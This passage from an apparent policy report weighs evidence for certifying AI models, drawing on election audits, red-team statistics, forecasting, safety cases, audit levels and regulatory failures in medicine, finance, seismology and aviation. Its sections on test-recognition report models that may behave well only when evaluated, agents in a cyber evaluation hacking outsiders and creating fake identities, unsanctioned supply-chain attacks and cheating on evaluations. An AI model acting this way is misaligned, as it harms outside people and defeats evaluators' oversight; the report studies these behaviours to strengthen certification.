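ballots, where α is the risk limit, μ is the diluted margin and γ is a safety factor slightly above 1. With γ at 1.039, a 5 per cent risk limit and a 2 per cent diluted margin, that comes to 311 ballots. The safety factor prevents a single bad error from forcing a full count. By the formulas in *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, finding a ballot that inflated the lead by one vote would add about 68 ballots to the sample, and finding one that inflated it by two would add about 340.

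The size of the electorate hardly affects how large a sample an audit needs. A 2016 race in New Hampshire, with about 725,000 ballots and a diluted margin of 2.3 per cent, would have needed a sample of 273. Comparing whole batches of ballots takes far more work. Georgia's 2022 audit examined more than 231,000 ballot cards, whereas Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

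The method assumes that the paper record is correct. If somebody swapped a box of ballots before the audit, the sample would confirm the wrong result. Verified Voting (2020), a group that promotes paper ballots, therefore requires reliable storage records and a proper chain of custody. Mohanty and colleagues call an audit of an unreliable paper trail "security theater".

### What a clean test result rules out

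If an AI model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public test sets such as AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. The last row below extends the calculation to one failure in a million.

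| True failure rate | Failure-free tests needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 AdvBench tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 99.9% |

The first row needs 299 tests for the same reason that the simple election audit needs 299 ballots. Election audits can use small samples because, unless the race is very close, only a fairly common error can change the winner. But an AI model can be dangerous even if it rarely fails. If a model handles 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million, it fails 100 times a day, and some of those failures may be serious.

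Seven of the eight test sets in Kaur's paper are large enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, but none can rule out one in 1,000, since the largest has 2,100 questions. Many of the questions are also variations on one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. If prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, 520 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 153 independent ones.

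Expert attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it does not break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 tests to provide as much evidence when the unsafe model's failure rate is one in 1,000 and the safe model's is half that. But if the campaign would also break 85 per cent of safe models, not breaking a model is weak evidence of safety, because the odds fall by only a third.

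Evaluators have to try their campaign on a model they know has the dangerous ability to learn which kind of campaign they are running. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often attacks on them succeed. A certifier should ask for that success rate. The number of prompts the attackers typed is much less useful, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has carried out one trial.

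Developers' published results often leave out even simpler information. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results at or near zero from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted separate challenges, with 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A zero would mean something different in each case, and a reported "0%" might be a small number rounded down. The comparison looked at selected documents, so it doesn't show how common these practices are. In Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, only one result came with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

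### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the tests. A perfect score therefore sets no limit on failures after release unless there is some reason to think that the tests represent real use. Suppose a model is safe in English and dangerous in Welsh, and an evaluator tests it a million times in English and finds no failures. The limit of three in a million is correct for English, but Welsh speakers could get a failure every time.

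Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from real chatbot users. The test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. They may still be good tests of misuse, since real attackers may also write unusual prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

A developer can make its tests more like real use by sampling its own users' past requests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The method builds on a 1953 estimate by the statistician I. J. Good, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If six kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 2,000 sessions,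 the estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 0.3 per cent.

A tester who checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look good will stop too early more often than the stated error rate allows. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating an upper limit that remains valid no matter how often the tester checks or when the tester stops. A certifier who let developers decide when to finish testing would need a limit like this.

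The guarantee still depends on drawing the test sessions from real use, or on knowing how the two differ. Nobody can sample what attackers will try next year. The limit also covers only how often new failures occur, not how bad they are. A 0.1 per cent chance of a new failure is fine if the failure is a badly formatted spreadsheet, but not if it is help with a pathogen.

### Models that recognise tests

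Unlike a ballot in an election audit, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. More testing of the same kind can't solve that problem. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, the tests expose 99 per cent of dangerous models, and every safe model passes. A model that passes then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well throughout, the chance rises to 5.3 per cent, and even a million more tests would leave it above 5 per cent.

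Models can learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

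The same month, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. The tests found no confirmed case. This is encouraging, but the AI Security Institute had warned in November 2025 that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch such attempts.

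Models can also do real harm in what they may believe is only a test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation. Its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by the AI agents against real people and organisations. The evaluators had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the agents took 19 actions to try to hack outsiders, including creating fake identities and trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The researchers weren't sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

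Anthropic found four incidents in which its model Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In those cases, it would at least be understandable for Claude to mistake the real internet for part of a simulation.

The AI Security Institute has also measured such behaviour in simulations. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the next model attacked less often, a certifier who saw only the lower rate couldn't tell whether that model was safer or just better at recognising tests.

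High scores can also mislead. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut may get credit for an ability it doesn't have, so someone has to check what it did as well as its score.

### The record of human forecasters

Since tests can't measure a catastrophic risk directly, the 2 per cent forecast has to come partly from judgement. The best-known attempt to collect such judgements was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran from June to October 2022. It had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting short-term questions, mostly about world affairs. They estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 12 per cent among the AI experts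 and 2.1 per cent among the superforecasters. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap.

In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts on questions whose answers were known by then. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and how much long-term danger they expected, so the results don't help a certifier choose between the long-term forecasts of 2.1 and 12 per cent.

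Another of its 2025 studies is closer to what a certifier would need. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Nobody knows whether the experts' risk estimates were any more accurate.

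Expert forecasts are still worth considering because the alternative is usually an unstated guess. When an expert writes down 1.5 per cent and the condition it depends on, others can challenge the estimate. But the certifier should treat such a figure as an informed opinion, backed by much less evidence than an error rate from a test.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce forecasts cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with people on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). If AI continued to improve at the same rate, it would match superforecasters around November 2026.

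By July 2026, it was hard to tell whether human or AI forecasters were better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the spring Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answered about fifty questions on current events. People took the first two places, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Only two of the ten best humans in the spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest, so luck played a large part. The post's best guess was that AI was very slightly better at finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

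One of these systems estimated a 7 per cent chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. It read 212 sources, and the forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Another system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. A certifier could therefore get a second opinion on every model for very little money. It should be careful about counting two AI forecasts as independent, though, because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, as the television networks did in Florida.

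There is also much less evidence about how these systems handle long-term or very unusual events. When two of the systems put the chance of a particular US–China treaty to slow AI at 1 and 2.2 per cent, the author, who favours such a treaty, didn't accept their answers. One reason was that AI experts had done better than superforecasters at predicting AI's development. The author admitted that this was "a bad look" for someone who expects other people to distrust good forecasts. A developer that dislikes a forecast of catastrophe will be able to raise the same objection, and will sometimes be right.

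### How long it takes to check a forecaster

Forecasters build up a track record slowly, even on US presidential elections, which are held regularly and have results everyone agrees on. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a hypothetical forecaster who picks the right winner three times in four with a pundit who flips a coin. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of having the better record. A forecaster who is right 55 per cent of the time needs 2,236 years.

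It takes even longer to tell good forecasters apart. Suppose the favourite always has an 89 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who always says 89 per cent would need 2,588 years to be reasonably sure of a better Brier score than one who always says 85.

Counting the states separately adds less evidence than it seems to, because forecast errors are usually correlated across states. If that correlation were 0.5, forecasts for 50 states would provide only about as much evidence as two independent forecasts. AI evaluators have the same problem when they forecast the risks of ten similarly trained models, or use one theory of criminal behavior for all ten.

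In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that Grimmer and colleagues had ignored most of the evidence by counting only who won, when forecasters also predict the margin. The elections of 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996 weren't close, and models based on the economy and other basic conditions correctly identified the favourites. Gelman thinks this is enough to show that good forecasts beat a coin flip. Grimmer and colleagues replied that it would take even longer to show that forecasters beat a sensible pundit, who would also have got the easy elections right.

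Gelman has the stronger argument about coin flips, but he agrees that results alone can't rank serious forecasters. Ranking them is the harder problem for a certifier, who has to decide whether to believe an evaluator's estimate of 2 per cent or a developer's estimate of 1 per cent. Telling those two rates apart by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 1,000 independent model-years.

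Gelman's point about margins suggests a faster way to learn how well evaluators forecast. They could forecast quantities, such as how many serious incidents a model will cause or how much its test scores will improve, and certifiers could see how far off they were. This would quickly expose the worst forecasters, and certifiers might also learn something from forecasts of near misses about how well evaluators can forecast catastrophes.

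### Safety cases

A safety case combines tests and forecasts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an organised argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. The developer usually writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a decision maker uses it. The case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so gaps in the argument count against the developer.

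Buhl and colleagues sketch an example with four parts:

- The scope describes the model and who can use it. It also allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with it. Once the model improves beyond the allowance, the developer has to write a new case.
- The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year.
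- The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, because it stays below a list of dangerous abilities.
- The evidence includes test results, a report from outside red-teamers, and experts' advice on which abilities belong on the list.

The evaluator's 2 per cent is 200,000 times the limit in that example. Nobody could show by observation that a model meets the limit, since the rule of three would require 30 million model-years without a catastrophe. The case for safety therefore has to rest almost entirely on argument. An outside reviewer can check that the tests took place, that the model stayed below the listed abilities and that the stated conclusions follow. It is much harder to check that the list is complete, or that a model below every ability on it has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster.

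Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and most people who work with them think they help. There is little empirical evidence either way. Critics say safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues present their example only as an illustration and don't claim it would be adequate even for near-term systems.

When a developer writes down its assumptions, the main benefit to a certifier is knowing where to disagree. If the developer has written that criminals would need at least two of the listed abilities, a specialist can challenge that assumption, which might go unnoticed in a 2 per cent forecast given without reasons.

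### Levels of assurance

A reviewer who sees only what the developer chooses to show can approve a neat argument built on false information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a finding. Higher levels require more time and access, and rely less on what the company says.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a finding | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
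|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and limited internal information | No evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with novel cyber-attacks | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews, the model without its safeguards | The company's tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
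| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and records | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

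In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, given some investment, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

AAL-1 is a weak basis for a certificate because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, and the finding covers only one system for a short time. A company might pass with its public chatbot while its staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. It might also loosen a filter the week after the audit. AAL-2 is much more useful because auditors can repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one it is selling. An AAL-2 audit would cost roughly $1 million, which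 is small compared with the $2 billion of benefits in the earlier example, but months of auditing could cause an expensive delay.

The levels measure confidence in a finding, whether or not the finding is favourable. An AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. None of the example findings gives the probability of a catastrophe. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its release procedure without knowing whether the procedure keeps the risk below 2 per cent, or whether a 2 per cent risk would be acceptable.

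Audit findings can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A certifier who relied on an audit would therefore need the developer to report changes to the model, its safeguards and its tools while the certificate was in force.

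## Advisers and certifiers in medicine, finance, earthquakes and aviation

No country has certified AI models on outside advice for long enough to show how the arrangement fails, but other fields have decades of experience. American drug regulators consult independent experts but make the decisions themselves. Financial regulators made legal requirements depend on private firms' forecasts. Italian officials used a panel of seismologists to calm a frightened town. American aviation regulators let aircraft makers' employees do much of the certifying.

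### Drug approval

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. In difficult cases it can convene an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists. The committee hears from the company and the agency in public and then usually votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

The FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The two agreed in 262 of 298 cases, or 88 per cent, and when they disagreed, the FDA was usually more lenient. By contrast, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) found that the FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations 22 per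 cent of the time between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than they were in three-quarters of those cases.

The contradiction seems to come mainly from how long the researchers waited. The earlier study followed each case for only a year, and Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs look quite different at that point:

| Disagreements over new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
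|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After one year, the FDA was the stricter side in 22 of 30 disagreements with its advisers, but by November 2022 it was stricter in only 5 of 25. Drugs approved after a negative vote typically took almost two years to get there, so new evidence may have arrived in many cases. The FDA rarely asked its advisers about any new evidence, and committees voted a second time on only eight drugs.

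An 88 per cent match doesn't show how much influence the advisers have, because they may persuade the agency or just be good at guessing what it was going to do. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the FDA sets up meetings to favour the decision it wants.

A vote also hides how sure the voters are. One cancer specialist explained a vote by saying, "It was 51-49 in my head". Such doubts seem fairly uncommon, though. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, found signs of difficulty in 92 of 990 statements that cancer advisers made about their votes.

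### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large, identically designed trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Later analysis made one trial look positive, while the other still showed no benefit.

FDA staff and Biogen then spent a year going over the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The two sides also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisers, and the FDA asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section.

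When the advisory committee met in November 2020, the FDA first asked it to vote on the favourable trial "without regard for" the unfavourable one. Eight members voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain. The FDA's last question was whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. Oakes (2020) reports in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* that the FDA's own statistician, Tristan Massie, saw no compelling evidence of a benefit. One adviser complained that the agency's presentation had simply repeated the company's conclusions.

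In April 2021 a council of senior FDA staff also responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if its effect on a measurable sign of disease is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Here the sign was the amount of plaque. The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021, after considering this route for about three weeks.

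Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chair on the same day in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He accepted that the conflicting trials left real uncertainty and argued that accelerated approval exists for such cases, which is a fair description of the law. But he acknowledged that the committee hadn't directly discussed this route. The FDA had asked its advisers about one standard and then approved the drug under a lower one. Henry and Ottaviani's model suggests that a certifier should rule out this kind of change in advance.

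Three advisers resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Several large hospitals declined to offer the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had predicted peak sales of up to $18 billion a year, but it took in $3 million in 2021. In January 2024 it dropped the drug and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness (Biogen 2024). We will therefore never learn from that trial whether the advisers were right. Later evidence was more favorable to the FDA's reasoning about plaque, since a similar antibody, lecanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023.

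The FDA did not follow its advisers' advice, but hospitals and insurers could read the same public record and make their own decisions. A similar public record would protect people less well from a dangerous AI model, because the people it harms may not be the ones deciding whether to buy it.

Congress responded in late 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* finds problems with three of them and recommends that the FDA define when its internal council must give advice. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any change. The FDA did agree to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

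The FDA has since consulted its outside advisers much less. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that it held 14 advisory meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before. An FDA official told reporters that the committees were slow and costly and that their members "do not do their homework". Three others told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a narrower count by the investment bank Jefferies, in which the FDA went against three of seven committee votes.

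In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of solid evidence for their benefits or safety. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) describes the result as a victory for the health secretary's agenda. If a certifier can choose the advisers and the question, or skip the meeting, formally independent advice may not constrain it much.

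### Credit ratings

Federal rules bar FDA advisers from meetings that could affect their finances, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, get most of their income from the organisations they rate.

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, given as a letter grade, with AAA the best. John Moody published the first ones in 1909 and sold them to investors. In 1936 American bank regulators banned banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gave official status to three agencies: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The economist White (2009), in *Statement of Lawrence J. White*,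 told the Senate that such rules gave private judgements "the force of law". S&P nevertheless told users, in a disclaimer printed under its ratings, not to rely on them for any investment decision.

In the early 1970s, the agencies had also switched to charging bond issuers for ratings. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that ratings had become "regulatory licenses", which issuers would buy for access to the market even if investors learned nothing from them.

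Mortgage bonds exposed the weakness of this arrangement. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell the income from them in slices. The lowest slices took the first losses, so the top ones could get an AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. The safety of the top slices depended on whether borrowers would default independently or all at once.

Suppose each loan in a pool of 100 has a 5 per cent chance of default, and the pool's top slice loses money only if more than 15 loans default. If the defaults are independent, the top slice has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of a loss. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance of a fall in house prices, and that each loan's default risk is 32 per cent if prices fall and 2 per cent otherwise. The average default risk is still 5 per cent, but the top slice now has about a 1 in 10 chance of a loss.

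House prices began to fall in 2006. The Senate inquiry report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) found that Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, and from July 2007 downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on such securities to junk. According to the report, as quoted in Insurance Journal (2011), these sudden downgrades were perhaps "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". Regulations made the damage worse, because a downgrade could force a bank or insurer to sell a bond or hold more capital against it.

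The issuer-pays model alone doesn't explain ratings so lax that an S&P employee joked in a 2007 message that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". White points out that issuers had been paying for three decades before anything this serious happened. Earlier, the agencies had so many clients that losing one hardly mattered, but a few large banks brought them most of the mortgage business and could take it to a competitor. White also notes that many other people shared the agencies' belief that house prices would keep rising. The Senate inquiry lists legal rules among the causes too, because they required some buyers to hold highly rated assets, which created pressure for inflated ratings.

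The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness. Since 2013, American banks have had to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer is likely to repay. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) concludes that the reform failed, because some rules still mention ratings and institutions still follow them mechanically. Partnoy had criticised the agencies since 1999 and may have been inclined to find failure. But Paul Kanjorski, a former congressman who helped write that part of the act and had reason to praise it, also told the Center for Public Integrity that the change was "minuscule". Repealing a rule that led people to rely on a private firm's opinion doesn't end that reliance once it is built into thousands of contracts and habits.

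The government also sued S&P for fraud in 2013, as White recounts in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*. S&P argued that its public statements about its independence were "puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on. It settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion without admitting to breaking the law. A law that makes an AI evaluator's forecast a condition of release should therefore also make the evaluator answerable for that forecast.

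### L'Aquila

The experts who met in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009 had no power to decide anything. Small tremors had been shaking the area for months, and a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had alarmed people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. The strongest tremor so far, with a magnitude of 4.1, struck on 30 March. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting in the city for the next day of the Major Risks Commission, the government's panel of scientific advisers. In a phone call that police happened to be recording, Bertolaso described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

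The meeting lasted about an hour. According to the minutes, the scientists said that nobody can predict earthquakes and that a large one was unlikely but impossible to rule out. The public heard a much more comforting message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who told a television interviewer shortly before the meeting that the scientific community saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that everyone have a glass of wine, and recommended a local red.

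The physics was wrong, because each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. It would take about 2,000 tremors like that of 30 March to release the energy of one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. An earthquake of that size struck at 3.32 a.m. on 6 April, after two noticeable tremors in the preceding hours, and killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some of the victims would normally have spent the night outdoors after such shocks, but stayed inside because of the official reassurance.

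Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk superficially and giving people false comfort. Many foreign scientists wrongly believed they were accused of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

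The appeal court rightly held responsible the official who had turned "unlikely" into "no danger". But none of the experts publicly corrected him in the six days before the earthquake.

Residents could have decided for themselves what level of risk to act on if anyone had given them a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tremors had raised the chance of a destructive earthquake that week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500. An earthquake would still have been very unlikely, but 200 times as likely as usual. A 1 in 500 chance is probably too low to justify evacuating a city of 70,000 people, but a family in an old stone house might sensibly spend a few nights in the car.

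After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission, led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan, how to do better. The commission recommended that authorities regularly publish earthquake probabilities, including low ones, and agree in advance which actions each level would trigger. It also recommended separating scientific advice from decisions about civil protection. Italy's geophysics institute has since built a system that updates its forecasts at least weekly.

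An AI evaluator could be in the same position if a minister or a developer announces its results. The AI Safety Institute's refusal to call any system "safe" therefore looks wise. An evaluator also needs the right to publish its results in its own words and to correct anyone who misreports them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. Since 1950 the law has let it delegate some of the work to qualified people outside the agency. For decades the FAA appointed these people individually, and they reported to it. Under a system it adopted in 2005, a manufacturer can choose its own employees to act for the FAA, and they report to company managers. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system.

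The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. The version Boeing first described to the FAA could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds.

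On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor made the MCAS software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the stronger version of MCAS, but that key certification engineers and those responsible for pilot training hadn't. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft to Boeing. Investigators for the House transport committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about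 the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary did not blame delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. Airline travel had also become far safer during the decades in which the agency increasingly delegated its work. But a review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had kept formal authority over MCAS but lost most of the real authority.

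In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that MCAS, if not fixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the 45-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the chance of another crash among the 350 or so then flying was about 2.4 per cent a year. The FAA had already warned pilots, which should have lowered the risk, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

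One crash doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong. But FAA managers accepted this risk on behalf of passengers who had never heard of it, and the public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing a year later. The roles of certifier and manufacturer were clearly divided then, but the agency had no public threshold for acceptable risk.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf. Managers who interfere with those employees' work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review critical design features before delegating decisions about them. Congress kept delegation largely because the FAA would otherwise have had to hire many more engineers. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the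 act reported that Boeing's employees in these roles could still face retaliation.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

In three of the four cases, somebody close to the decision had already raised the right doubt. The FDA had Massie's analysis, the commission had recorded in its minutes that nobody could rule out a large earthquake, and Boeing had its pilot's simulator result. A rule that such doubts must reach the certifier and the public unedited would have helped more than better experts. The rating agencies are a partial exception, because many of their analysts seem to have believed in the flawed models.

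These cases are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often each arrangement fails. Only the FDA's advisory votes have been fully counted, and even there nobody knows how many of the 36 disagreements were mistakes. One aircraft is not enough evidence to conclude that outside advice always works better than delegation.

AI certifiers will also have less time and less experience to draw on. The FAA took five years to certify the 737 MAX, while AI developers may release several models in a few months. After a second 737 MAX crashed, investigators could compare flight recordings from two aircraft of the same design. Regulators could also ground every 737 MAX within days, whereas nobody can withdraw an AI model from use once its weights are public.

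The closest parallel to AI evaluators may be the agencies that rated mortgage bonds in 2006. They had almost a century of data on ordinary bonds, but they were judging a new product whose short history included no nationwide fall in house prices. AI evaluators have a few years of data on models that keep changing, and no catastrophe to check their forecasts against. Real-world incidents so far, such as the AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026, have been few and comparatively minor.

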